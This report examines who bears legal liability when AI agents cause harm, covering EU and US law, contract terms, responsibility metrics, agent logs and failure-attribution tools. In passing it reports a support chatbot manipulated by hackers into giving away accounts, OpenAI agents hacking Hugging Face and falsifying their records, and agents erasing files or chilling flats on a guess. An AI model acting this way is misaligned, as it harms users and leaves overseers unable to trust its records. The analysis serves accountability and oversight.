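| Incident | Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die (2024) | Google | None, because the student was using it privately |
| Hackers persuaded Meta's support chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts (2026) | Meta | Meta |
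| A warehouse robot punctured a can of bear repellent and put 24 workers in hospital (2018) | Unknown | Amazon |

Deployers were harder to identify than providers. Agreement between two AI coders was 0.86 to 0.92 for providers and 0.66 to 0.84 for deployers, where 1 is perfect. Public databases also differ in how they use the term "deployer", and one lists both Meta and the hackers in the Instagram case as deployers. An injured person who has to name the right defendant may face the same difficulty with less information.

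Companies' filings had already mentioned the relevant type of risk in 58% of incidents where the company had only provided the system, 38% where it had both provided and deployed it, and 24% where it had only deployed it. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that deployers may rely on general warnings about faulty products, which can miss risks specific to AI, such as a provider changing the system without telling the deployer.

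The gap might also reflect the habits of a few companies, since five of them account for 76% of the incidents. Tesla had disclosed the relevant risk before 93% of its incidents, while Amazon had done so before only 8 of its 150. The sample also leaves out companies that don't file with the US regulator, including OpenAI, which the databases link to more incidents than any listed company except Alphabet. Still, the figures fit Reed and colleagues' account, in which the organisation using a system often knows least about how it fails.

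### What the EU's AI Act requires of each

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, gives providers and deployers separate duties. The incident study based its definitions of these roles closely on the Act's. Most of the duties concern "high-risk" systems, such as those that rank job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness.

| | Provider of a high-risk system | Deployer of a high-risk system |
|---|---|---|
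| Before use | Assess and reduce the risks, test the system and write instructions for using it | Follow the instructions and appoint competent people to oversee the system |
| Data | Check the quality of the training data | Make sure that any input data it controls is relevant |
| During use | Monitor the system and correct or withdraw it if it is faulty | Monitor the system, and stop using it and tell the provider if it seems dangerous |
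| Records | Build in automatic logging | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months |

The duties partly make up for the provider and the deployer knowing different things. The provider shares what it knows through instructions, and the deployer reports its experience back. This works best for risks that one side already knows about, and less well for risks that appear only when the system is used with the deployer's equipment.

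A deployer can also become a provider under Article 25 if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies such a system, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. Suppose an employer buys a general-purpose chatbot and tells it to rank job applicants. If the chatbot's maker never intended it for recruitment, that instruction alone probably makes the employer the provider of a high-risk system. The employer then takes on a provider's testing, documentation and monitoring duties.

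The EU AI Act defines a system's intended purpose by what its provider says in instructions, advertising and technical documents. A provider can therefore influence who has the heavier duties that apply to high-risk systems. If it advertises a chatbot for recruitment, it has those duties itself. If it rules out recruitment, an employer that uses the chatbot for recruitment anyway takes them on. The original provider must normally give the employer information and technical help, but not if it clearly said that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. This is fair to a provider whose warning was ignored, but it leaves the employer with the most demanding duties even though it knows less about the model than the provider does.

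The Act takes effect in stages. Its bans on certain practices have applied since February 2025, and its duties for makers of general-purpose models since August 2025. Most duties for high-risk systems were originally due to apply from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as recruitment, and until August 2028 at the latest for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules.

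Authorities enforce the Act mainly through fines, which can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaches of these duties. The Act doesn't give injured people a right to compensation, and software that adjusts the heating in one landlord's flats probably isn't high-risk anyway, so Mrs Lind would have to rely on other laws.

### Compensation under the Product Liability Directive

Under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, from 2024, a manufacturer must compensate people injured by its defective products, even if it was careful. EU countries have until December 9, 2026 to write the directive into national law, and it covers products that reach the market after that date.

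The directive treats software as a product, including AI systems that customers use over the internet. It excludes free and open-source software unless it is supplied commercially. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. To decide this, courts consider how people can be expected to use the product and the effects of any ability it has to learn after sale.

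Mrs Lind could argue that a heating agent is defective if an everyday phrase can lead it to chill an occupied flat. The developer might answer that the housing company chose the phrase. She could reply that customers often write loosely, so a developer should expect vague instructions as part of normal use. If the court agrees that the agent was defective, the developer has to pay her in full, even if the housing company contributed to the harm, and then try to recover a share from the company.

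The housing company isn't a manufacturer under the directive, so she would have to sue it under national law and usually prove that it was careless. The Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make such claims easier, but withdrew it in 2025.

#### Changes after sale and parts made by others

Under the old rules, a manufacturer could avoid liability by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when the product left its hands. Under the new directive, a manufacturer that still controls its product can't use this defence for defects that come from its updates, or from its failure to supply updates needed for safety. This answers part of Matthias's argument about learning machines, because a developer can't avoid liability merely by showing that its system changed after the sale. Another company that substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control, and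 then supplies it or puts it into service, becomes liable as a manufacturer. An ordinary instruction such as the housing company's would hardly count as a substantial modification.

Suppose, though, that a small software firm had built the heating agent on a large developer's language model. The firm makes the finished product and the developer makes a component. If the component is defective, Mrs Lind can claim the full amount from either. But the developer is exempt if the defect comes from the design of the finished product or from the firm's instructions to the developer.

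The exemption resembles the rule that protected Spearin, who built a sewer to the government's plans. It suits a factory that makes a valve to a customer's drawings, but it isn't obvious that a system prompt counts as an instruction to a developer that has never seen it. The developer would have a better defence in arguing that the deployer designed a product that could turn off someone's heating without checking whether anyone was at home.

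#### Evidence and presumptions

A claimant normally has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, which is hard when the evidence is inside a company's computers. The directive helps in two ways. Once a claimant has made a plausible case, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. Courts must also presume that a product was defective in any of these situations:

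- The manufacturer fails to disclose evidence that the court has ordered it to disclose.
- The product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of damage.
- The damage came from an obvious malfunction during ordinary use.

A court can also presume a defect, or that the defect caused the damage, if technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely. The manufacturer can try to rebut any of these presumptions. The presumption about safety rules connects the directive to the AI Act, since a provider that neglected its duties under the Act may find it harder to defend a damages claim.

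The directive covers death, injury, and damage to private property and private data, but not purely financial losses or discrimination by itself. Jake Moffatt, who lost only the price difference on his Air Canada ticket, couldn't have used it. A country may also exempt a manufacturer from liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. Developers will find that defence hard to use for an agent that guesses, because Ji, Huang and their colleagues have measured how often agents guess.

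### Negligence, design defects and two US cases

In the United States, an injured person mostly relies on older, general law. To win a negligence claim, Mrs Lind would have to show that a company's carelessness caused her injury. In design defect claims, courts in many states ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have avoided the harm. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Agentic AI Part II*, a law firm's guide, predicts claims that an agent lacked guardrails or should have required human approval before a high-stakes action. In her case, the safer design might be an agent that asks for approval before letting any flat fall below 15°C.

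Negligence depends on what a company could foresee, which may be little if it can't inspect the system it uses. Reed and colleagues cite the legal scholar Andrew Selbst's view that many AI errors, perhaps most, are unforeseeable unless the system is explainable. That seems too pessimistic for the housing company, which didn't need to understand the model to realise that a hallway sensor can't detect someone in bed.

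*Mobley v. Workday* concerns a supplier's liability for decisions that its customers would once have made themselves. Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's hiring software, and says they all rejected him. He claims the software discriminated against him because of his race, age and disability. Workday argued that the discrimination laws didn't apply to it because it wasn't the employer.

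In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let Mobley's case against Workday continue on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. Mobley alleged that the software took part in deciding whom to reject, rather than just applying the employers' criteria by rote. On this reasoning, the more a supplier's system elaborates an employer's criteria by filling in missing detail, the stronger the argument that the supplier is doing the employer's job and should be liable for how it does it. In May 2025 Lin let applicants aged 40 and over join the age claim. The rulings didn't decide whether the software discriminates, and they don't excuse the employers.

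*Garcia v. Character Technologies* tested whether a chatbot is a product. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* includes it among several recent decisions that have begun to apply product liability to AI. Megan Garcia sued after her 14-year-old son, who had spent months talking to a chatbot on Character.AI, died by suicide. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let Garcia proceed with product claims about the app's design, such as its failure to check users' ages, but not with those about the ideas in the chatbot's messages. The judge also allowed a claim against Google as an alleged component maker. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury will decide whether the design was defective.

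An agent that turns off heating is easier to treat as a product than a chatbot, because the harm comes from what the agent does rather than what it expresses. *Garcia* is only a trial court's ruling on whether a case could continue, so other courts don't have to follow it.

### The bills before Congress

The Trump administration prefers lawsuits to new safety rules. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has told Congress that making creators liable is the best guarantee of safety. But existing law may not make clear whether the builder or the business user is to blame. The law professor Gabriel Weil warns that an AI agent could do something that would be a crime for a human, "and yet no one could be liable under current law". His concern is valid for hacking, because the main federal statute requires intent.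 But someone in Mrs Lind's position could still have a claim, because negligence doesn't require intent.

On October 1, 2026, Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, which deals with hacking. MeriTalk describes separate liability tests for developers and operators. A developer would be liable if it knew, or had reason to know, that its agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. An operator would be liable if it knowingly ran an agent that recklessly caused damage by hacking.

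The test for the developer's liability resembles negligence. It depends on what the agent can do and how well the developer has restrained it, regardless of the customer's instruction. Under this test, OpenAI could hardly claim ignorance of its models' hacking ability, since it was measuring that ability when they attacked Hugging Face. The dispute would be about whether its safeguards were reasonable.

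The operator's test is harder to apply because, in MeriTalk's summary, the agent has to be reckless. If courts look for recklessness in the agent's behaviour, a company could be liable even if it supervised the agent carefully. If they look for recklessness in the company instead, a company that had no idea what its agent was doing would probably not be liable. Suppose a shop tells its agent to "find out what our competitors charge", and the agent breaks into a rival's database. Under the second reading, the vague instruction would help the shop unless it had reason to suspect that the agent might break in.

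Representative Lori Trahan released a draft bill on October 7, which Targeted News Service calls the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act. Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that it would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. California's AB 316 only stops companies from blaming the system's autonomy, but according to Stanciuc, Trahan's draft would also make developers liable even if they had taken reasonable care.

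Two older proposals cover deployers in more detail. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AI LEAD Act* has separate provisions for developers and deployers. The other proposal, the Trump America AI Act, is a draft that Senator Marsha Blackburn released in March (Barnes & Thornburg, *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability*, 2026).

| Proposal | Developer | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
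| AI Agent Accountability Act | Liable for hacking if it lacked reasonable safeguards against an ability it knew or should have known about | Liable if it knowingly runs an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage |
| CLAIM Act draft | Liable even if it took reasonable care | Not the draft's main target |
| AI LEAD Act | Liable for defective design, failure to warn or a broken express warranty, and in some cases without fault | Liable for unauthorised changes or misuse |
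| Trump America AI Act draft | Liable for negligence or a broken warranty, and in some cases without fault | Liable as a developer if it substantially modifies the system or intentionally misuses it |

According to National Law Review, the AI LEAD Act lets a deployer ask the court to dismiss the claim against it if the developer is available and solvent. This partly makes the deployer a fallback defendant for cases where the developer is bankrupt or out of reach. None of the four proposals clearly covers a deployer that uses an unmodified system for its proper purpose but writes a careless instruction. Whether carelessness counts as "misuse" would matter a great deal to the housing company.

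MultiState's *Who Pays When AI Causes Harm?* reports that some states have proposed joint liability for developers and deployers, while others would protect companies that follow a recognised risk-management framework. Such protection rewards careful procedures, but it could leave someone in Mrs Lind's position uncompensated if both companies had followed a framework.

### Contracts that make the customer "solely responsible"

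Congress is considering making developers liable, but Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) reports that a major AI provider, which it doesn't name, has updated its commercial terms to make business customers "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. Terms written specifically for agents still seem to be unusual. Lathrop GPM's *What Are Agentic AI Systems?* describes a review of contracts for agent platforms, most of which contained only standard disclaimers. Many contracts may therefore use the same wording to cover an agent's wrong guess and a chatbot's inaccurate answer.

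A term like this binds the housing company but not Mrs Lind, who never agreed to it. PYMNTS quotes advice from the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit that contracts between businesses and vendors "do not bind consumers or regulators". The firm adds that courts may look closely at a disclaimer by a company that designed the agent or controlled it in practice.

How the contract divides the loss between the companies depends on its wording. Suppose Mrs Lind wins her full damages of $100,000 from the developer. If the contract only says that the housing company is responsible for mistakes, the developer may have to argue about whether this entitles it to repayment. If the contract contains an indemnity, which is a promise to cover someone else's losses, the housing company has to repay the $100,000. If the housing company has only $30,000, the developer still bears the other $70,000. Had Mrs Lind been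 able to sue only the housing company, she would have lost that $70,000 herself, so the right to sue the developer matters more to her than any change to the contract.

There is a reasonable case for letting businesses make such agreements, because a developer can't estimate the risk of uses it knows nothing about, and a customer may prefer a lower price and its own insurance. The case is weaker when the customer is small and has to accept standard terms. An indemnity also reduces the developer's reason to train its agent to ask about unclear instructions, because someone else pays for the agent's wrong guesses.

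Several proposals would therefore restrict these terms. The AI LEAD Act has a section on "unconscionable" limits to liability, and Blackburn's draft would make contract terms unenforceable if they unreasonably limit liability. The Institute for Law & AI recommends that Congress consider limits on powerful developers' use of indemnities. In Europe, the Product Liability Directive already prevents a manufacturer from using a contract to reduce what it owes an injured person, though companies can generally agree how to share the cost among themselves.

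### Should the developer, the deployer or both bear the loss?

Supporters of developer liability point out that a developer can fix a fault once for all its customers. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) argues that liability gives companies a financial reason to find risks and build protections before release. The incident study offers indirect support, because companies' filings mostly covered harms that could cost them money and almost never covered harms to society as a whole. However, the study measured what companies disclosed, not how safe they made their systems.

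The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI, has drafted a model bill that would make developers of the most advanced AI models liable for all catastrophic harm their models cause. Victims wouldn't have to prove a defect, and deployers would be exempt. The bill also addresses contracts that force others to indemnify a developer. It wouldn't help Mrs Lind, because her injury isn't a catastrophe. A second model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) might help her, since it would treat advanced models as products and their developers as manufacturers, unless someone else had substantially altered the model.

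The main argument for deployer liability is that the deployer chooses the task and knows the setting. Wang and colleagues recommend that regulation focus on how people use AI, because rules for a general-purpose model must cover so many uses that they can't address any of them in much detail. The deployer also profits from the use and often has a relationship with the person it harms, as a landlord does with a tenant. But the deployer can't retrain the model and may not have the money to pay damages.

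The Institute for Law & AI favours joint and several liability, which lets a victim collect the full amount from any liable company and leaves the companies to divide it afterwards. This protects victims if one defendant is bankrupt and spares them from working out which company was more at fault. However, a company that was only slightly at fault may have to pay the full amount if it is the only one with any money. Reed and colleagues, who write about regulation more than compensation, would keep the organisation that uses the system primarily responsible but also give its suppliers duties that reflect their contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm.

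It matters that both companies have a reason to be careful, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that, without precautions, each customer's use of the heating agent has a 1% chance per year of causing an injury that costs $100,000. For $100 per customer, the developer could train the agent to ask when it is unsure. For another $100, the deployer could define "empty" and have someone on call to answer questions.

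| Who takes precautions | Cost of precautions | Chance of injury | Expected cost of injury | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $0 | 1.0% | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Developer only | $100 | 0.4% | $400 | $500 |
| Deployer only | $100 | 0.5% | $500 | $600 |
| Both | $200 | 0.1% | $100 | $300 |

The total cost is lowest when both the developer and the deployer take precautions. If the developer alone is liable, the deployer saves nothing by taking precautions, so the total is $500. If the deployer alone is liable, the developer has no reason to take precautions, and the total is $600. If they split every loss equally, both have enough reason to take precautions. Once the developer has done so, the deployer's precautions reduce expected harm by $300, which saves the deployer $150, more than the $100 it spends on them.

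However, an equal split doesn't always lead companies to take worthwhile precautions. If the deployer's precautions cost $200, they would still be worth taking, because they prevent $300 of harm. But the deployer would save only $150, so it wouldn't take them. A better rule would divide the loss according to fault, so that a careless company dealing with a careful one pays for everything. The deployer would then face $400 in expected liability if it did nothing, which is enough reason to spend $200. This rule is harder to apply, because a court has to find out what each company did and could have done.

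Contracts can soften these results. A developer that is solely liable could charge less to customers who keep someone on call, or refuse to supply those who don't. A deployer with enough bargaining power could insist on an agent that asks for clarification. Neither is likely when thousands of small customers accept the same terms online.

### Applying the rules to the vague instruction

For Mrs Lind, the Product Liability Directive and the CLAIM Act draft both favour a claim against the developer, although under the directive she would have to show that the agent was defective. Under US negligence law she could sue either company or both, but she would have to show what each one did wrong. Under the AI LEAD Act she would probably claim against the developer first. A "solely responsible" term would then shift some or all of the loss to the housing company.

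This last step is hard to justify on the facts so far. The developer could expect customers to write phrases like "empty flats", and it released an agent that acted on a guess when a wrong guess could injure someone. The housing company's share should reflect that only it knew the sensors couldn't detect a person in bed. If it bore the entire loss, it would also be paying for the agent's tendency to guess, which it didn't know about and couldn't change.

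Small differences in the facts would change how liability is divided. If the developer's instructions had warned that the agent can't tell a sleeping tenant from an empty flat, the housing company would have known about this limitation and should bear most of the loss.

If the housing company had written "turn the heating down in any flat with no movement for 12 hours", it would have chosen the wrong rule itself, like the shop that told its agent exactly which accounts to delete. The developer should still bear part of the loss if it had sold the agent specifically to control heating in people's homes, because the price would then have covered a basic safeguard against freezing a tenant.

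## Can it be shown afterwards whose choice caused the harm?

A court can divide a loss by fault only if it can determine what each party's choice contributed. This is difficult when several choices combined to cause the harm. In an invented example, a wedding photography studio uses an AI agent to manage its files. An employee asks it to "clear some space on the drive", and the agent erases the only copies of one couple's photographs. The developer had chosen default settings that let the agent erase files immediately instead of keeping them recoverable for 30 days. The studio had added a vague standing instruction not to "leave old copies lying around".

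### Degrees of causal responsibility

Under the usual test of causation, a choice caused a harm if the harm would not have happened without it. The test works well if the agent erases files immediately only when its settings allow this and the studio's instruction seems to call for it. Changing the settings, the instruction or the request would then have saved the photographs, so each was a cause. But suppose either the settings or the instruction alone would have made the agent erase the files immediately. Changing only one of them would not have saved the photographs, so the test implies that neither company caused the loss.

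*Responsibility and Blame* (Chockler and Halpern, 2004) proposed a measure that avoids this result. A party's degree of responsibility is 1/(*k* + 1), where *k* is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that party's choice. If a candidate wins an election 6–5, each of the winner's six votes was decisive, so *k* is 0 and each of those voters has a degree of 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote mattered, so each voter's degree is 1/6. A party whose choice wasn't a cause has a degree of 0.

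| Choice | If the loss required all three choices | If the settings or the instruction was enough |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's settings | 1 | 1/2 |
| Studio's instruction | 1 | 1/2 |
| Employee's request | 1 | 1 |

In the right-hand column, the developer's settings become decisive only once the studio's instruction changes, and vice versa, so *k* is 1 for both. The employee's *k* is 0, because the agent wouldn't have deleted anything without the request.

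These degrees aren't shares of the damages, since they can add up to more than 1. Using them to set damages would also reward a developer for having careless customers. If the studio had written a clear instruction, the developer's degree in the right-hand column would have been 1 instead of 1/2, with the same settings.

*A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) objects that the measure considers only the smallest responsible group a party belongs to, even when the party belongs to several. The paper instead uses the Shapley value, which averages what a party adds to a group over every order in which the parties could join. In the right-hand column, if a group counts as successful when its members could together have prevented the loss, the employee gets 2/3 and each company gets 1/6. These shares add up to 1, but they put most of the responsibility on the person who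 made an ordinary request. The employee had the most power to prevent the loss but no obvious reason to use it.

The result also depends on how much detail the analysis includes. In one of Chockler and Halpern's examples, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock gets there first. If the analysis includes only who threw, each has a degree of responsibility of 1/2. If it also includes whose rock hit the bottle, Suzy's degree is 1 and Billy's is 0. (Suzy's returns to 1/2 if the analyst rules out Billy throwing and missing, because he never misses.) A log can supply this kind of detail. If the studio's log shows that the settings triggered the erasure before the agent consulted the instruction, the instruction was not a cause.

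### Blame depends on what a party believed

Chockler and Halpern define a party's degree of blame as its expected degree of responsibility, given what it believed before it acted. If ten marksmen shoot a prisoner and only one has a live bullet, but none of them knows which one, the marksman with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0. But each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

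Suppose the studio's employee thought there was a 2% chance that the agent would permanently erase something irreplaceable. The employee had the highest degree of responsibility, but their degree of blame is only 0.02 × 1 = 0.02. The developer knew its own settings and assumed that somebody would eventually make such a request. It also expected one customer in five to give an instruction that was enough by itself to cause the loss, so its degree of blame is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 1/2 = 0.9.

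The studio's blame depends on whose beliefs are used to calculate it. If they are the studio's own, and it never considered that its instruction might lead the agent to erase files, its blame is 0. Chockler and Halpern discuss a doctor who didn't know that a drug was dangerous for people with high blood pressure. A lawyer might argue that the doctor should have known, so the blame should be calculated from the beliefs a careful doctor would have had. The same argument would apply to the studio if the agent's manual explained how it read such instructions. A log may record whether anyone opened the manual, but whether they should have read it is a legal or moral question.

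Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave out a party's intentions and alternatives, which moral judgments usually require. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) also reviews a refined definition of cause that takes account of what is normal. Employees routinely ask for more space, so this definition might shift attention from the request to the unusual settings.

### A provenance record and its weights

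Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* that AI agents should produce the evidence for such calculations while running. This provenance record would link each component of a system to the party that built or runs it, and document what that party could reasonably have foreseen.

One proposal defines a party's causal contribution, κ, as the probability of harm in the actual run minus its probability in the same run without that party's decisions. If the photographs had a 90% chance of being lost, and safer settings would have cut this to 30%, the developer's κ is 0.6. A party's responsibility is proportional to κ if the party could reasonably have foreseen the harm, and zero otherwise. Any remaining responsibility goes to institutions that could have closed the gap, for example through standards or monitoring, but failed to.

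This formula works poorly when either the settings or the instruction alone was enough to cause the harm. Removing just one leaves the probability of harm unchanged, so κ is 0 for both companies. The employee's κ is high, but if the employee couldn't reasonably have foreseen the loss, the formula, taken literally, assigns no responsibility to any of the three and all of it to institutions. Chockler and Halpern's measure was meant to solve this problem. Hu and colleagues describe κ as a theoretical guide that investigators would approximate, for example by replaying runs, so an investigator could also change both choices together and see what happens.

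Hu and colleagues then represent responsibility as a "responsibility tensor", a three-way table with an entry for each combination of party, harm and dimension of responsibility, such as law, standards or professionalism. A party's overall responsibility for a harm is Σ *wₖRₖ*, where *Rₖ* is its entry on dimension *k* and *wₖ* is that dimension's weight. The weights add up to 1.

Suppose the developer in the studio's case mainly broke technical standards by providing no way to recover files, while the studio mainly failed in its professional duty to protect clients' work.

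| Party | Standards | Professionalism | Overall, if standards weigh 0.7 | Overall, if standards weigh 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| Studio | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.38 | 0.62 |

Changing the weights makes the studio the more responsible party, although the facts are the same, so choosing the weights means judging which duties matter more. Hu and colleagues leave that choice to "domain-specific governance", with weights agreed and documented before deployment. They concede that no single weighting can be legitimate to people with different values, but argue that when the weights are explicit, people can at least see and contest the disagreement. That is better than hiding the judgment in a verdict. But if a developer wrote the weights into standard terms that its customers had to accept, the weights would mostly reflect the developer's values.

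The weights are also hard to reconcile with the rule that responsibility is proportional to causal contribution, because changing them doesn't change what anyone caused. The rule can hold under every choice of weights only if the ratio between the parties' entries is the same on every dimension, in which case the weights make no difference.

Hu and colleagues illustrate their method with an agent that navigates websites. A monitoring program flagged a poorly targeted search a quarter of the way through the run, and later a detour to an outside search engine. They attribute the search to the developer of the agent's search skill, who hadn't specified its limits, and the detour to the platform's operator, who hadn't enforced any. People judged whose duty it was to prevent these steps, as the monitor had learned only that runs containing them often fail.

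Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, doubts that anyone can always trace an agent's decision back to a particular human. His "Downstream Principle" makes whoever accepts an input and acts on it responsible for doing so. The agent is responsible for acting on the language model's suggestion, its owner is ultimately responsible for the agent, and the end user is responsible for using the service at all. This requires less tracing, but it tends to push responsibility towards people like the studio's employee, who know least about how the system works. Burgess allows blame to shift if somebody upstream was negligent, but investigators then need records again.

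### How well programs can find the failing step

Finding the cause of a failure in an agent's log is slow. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) covers 184 failures from 127 multi-agent AI systems. Three experts spent about 84 hours identifying the agent and the step responsible for each failure, and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their initial answers. They looked for a "decisive error", meaning a mistake that, if corrected, would have turned the failure into a success. If there were several, they chose the earliest.

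The researchers then asked language models to do the same. When a model read the whole log at once, it named the right agent in 53.5% of cases. Models were best at finding the exact step when they read the log one step at a time, but they succeeded in only 14.2% of cases, compared with about 12% for random guesses. They did better at identifying which agent caused the most failures across many logs, which is more useful to an engineer than to someone harmed in a single incident.

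Experts can also disagree about the right answer. Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTRX*, look for the first failure from which the system never recovers. In one log, Zhang and colleagues' experts had blamed a web-browsing agent for failing to open a document at step 3. Barke and colleagues instead blame a second agent, which tried to open a file that didn't exist at step 33, because the system had recovered from the first failure by handing the job to that agent.

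Their program, AgentRx, derives rules from an agent's tools and policies, checks each step against them, and gives a language model the list of violations. A newer method, *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), maps which steps used information from earlier ones and traces an error back to its source. In one case, an agent retrieved a correct table of films, another agent overlooked an entry, and a later step repeated the wrong total. DeFA correctly traced the error to the agent that overlooked the entry.

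Deng and colleagues compared the methods on Zhang's collection of failures, Who&When, and on 300 text runs from a newer collection, Who&When Pro. The last three rows below all use GLM-5.2, a recent language model.

| Method | Who&When: agent | Who&When: step | Pro: agent | Pro: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best results in 2025 | 53.5% | 14.2% | – | – |
| Whole log at once | 62.5% | 17.9% | 67.4% | 69.7% |
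| AgentRx | 59.8% | 38.6% | 66.3% | 68.0% |
| DeFA | 72.3% | 52.7% | 85.4% | 80.3% |

Attribution methods have improved substantially since 2025, but even DeFA picks the wrong step almost half the time on Who&When. Naming the agent is easier than naming the step because a method can choose the right agent but the wrong one of its many turns, as *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) explains. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found that every method it compared was more accurate at naming the agent than the step.

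The higher figures for Who&When Pro are partly due to how it was made. According to *ReCast* (2026), its creators inserted one controlled error into each successful run and kept the 12,326 runs that then failed. The cause of each failure is therefore known rather than judged by experts. But a single planted error is probably easier to spot than the several mistakes that real failures often contain. DeFA also often found the right step without the right explanation, identifying the type of error correctly in at most 41% of these runs.

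All these methods have a larger limitation when used to divide responsibility between companies. The "agents" they identify are parts of a system, and those parts may all come from one developer. Because a decisive error has to be a step in the run, the methods also can't identify default settings or a standing instruction that someone wrote beforehand.

### A failure attributed to the user

Barke and colleagues' classification of failures partly covers instructions, because one of its nine categories is "under-specified user intent". That category accounts for 13 of the 39 failures they studied in τ-bench, a test in which an agent serves retail customers played by a language model that follows a written script.

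In one of these runs, the customer wants a black lamp and the shop sells several. Barke and colleagues list the missing detail as the root cause and the "failed agent" as "User", but they explain that the *task instruction*, meaning the script, didn't specify which lamp. Only the script's author could have supplied that detail, because the simulated customer had never received it and couldn't have given it to the shop's agent even if asked. The run counts as a failure because the agent's actions didn't match the author's answer key, though a real customer who asked for any black lamp might have been satisfied.

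Another run has the same category and the same "User" label for a different fault. Its script included a change of address that the simulated customer never mentioned, so this time the omission really was the customer's.

The label can also leave out the agent's part in a mistake. The checklist for this category includes whether the agent went ahead without the missing information or failed to ask for it when needed. A real customer knows which lamp she wants, so an agent that picked one without asking her would share responsibility for the mistake. A company could use an entry labelled only "User" to blame its customers.

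AgentRx itself misclassified all 13 τ-bench failures in this category in each of three runs, even with its checklist and list of violations. It did much better when an agent had misread a tool's output, where a specific step contradicts the evidence. In an underspecified request the fault is something missing, which is harder to find in a log.

### Checking for other readings before the agent acts

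A vague request may be easier to detect before the agent acts on it. In *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis*, She, Liang and Kang (2026) built a program called ProvenanceGuard that checks an agent's proposed action before the agent can change anything. It checks whether the chosen tool suits the task and whether details such as names and amounts come from the request or earlier results. It then checks whether the available information would support a different action equally well. For this last check, the program hides the proposed action from the language model so that the model can't simply justify it.

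For example, if a user tells an agent to "handle" a payment request, the agent could pay it, reject it or ask the user what to do. ProvenanceGuard would block a payment even if the user wanted the agent to pay. In this report's terms, it detects ambiguity rather than interpretation errors.

She and colleagues compared it with simply asking a language model whether the action was misaligned, and averaged the results over 11 models.

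| | Simple question | ProvenanceGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned runs missed, mostly vague requests (148 runs) | 44.3% | 2.1% |
| Misaligned runs missed, office tasks (62 runs) | 32.4% | 18.7% |
| Properly aligned runs interrupted (34 runs) | 10.9% | 14.5% |
| Successful office runs interrupted (326 runs) | 31.2% | 13.0% |

The method is best at detecting vague requests, which AgentRx never detected in τ-bench. The 34 runs are too few to tell whether its slightly higher rate of needless interruptions is due to chance. The method costs about a cent per case, roughly four times as much as the simple question.

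ProvenanceGuard relies on the agent's own plan, so it can approve a step that fits a plan the user never wanted. It also can't check text the agent writes, such as the body of an email. Still, its output would be useful evidence after an accident. If the studio's agent had run such a check, the log would show that the request had several reasonable readings and that someone could have known this before the files disappeared.

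### What a log should contain

When a system elaborates its own objective, the log should show how the system got from the original wording to what it did. For the studio, the entries might look like this.

| Record | Possible entry | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording, with authors and dates | The employee's request and the studio's standing instruction | Who wrote each part, and what it left open |
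| Readings considered | Clear temporary files, archive old weddings, or erase them | Whether the ambiguity was visible beforehand |
| Reading chosen, and why | Erase old weddings immediately, as the default settings require | Whether the settings or the instruction led to the erasure |
| Question asked, and any reply | None, because the studio had turned questions off | Who could still have prevented the loss |

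The log should also record the model version and settings, so that an investigator can run the task again with a clearer instruction or safer settings. Repeat runs can show what probably caused the harm in the original run but can't prove it, because agents often respond differently to the same vague instruction. If the agent erases the photographs in 90 of 100 repeat runs with the original instruction but in only five of 100 with a clearer one, that is strong evidence that the studio's wording mattered.

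A separate program should record the readings before the agent acts and store them where the agent can't change them. Some of OpenAI's agents falsified their records during the attack on Hugging Face, and even an honest agent's explanation may not reflect what led it to act. Companies also have an interest in what the records show, since a log may incriminate the company that keeps it. Courts can discourage concealment. For example, EU law presumes that a product is defective if its maker withheld evidence.

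Even a complete log can't prove why the model acted on one reading rather than another. Suppose the settings had left the choice open and the agent erased the files. The log could be the same whether the agent had learned this from annotators who preferred quick results, from a judge model that treated "tidy" as "empty", or from a reward for freeing as much space as possible.

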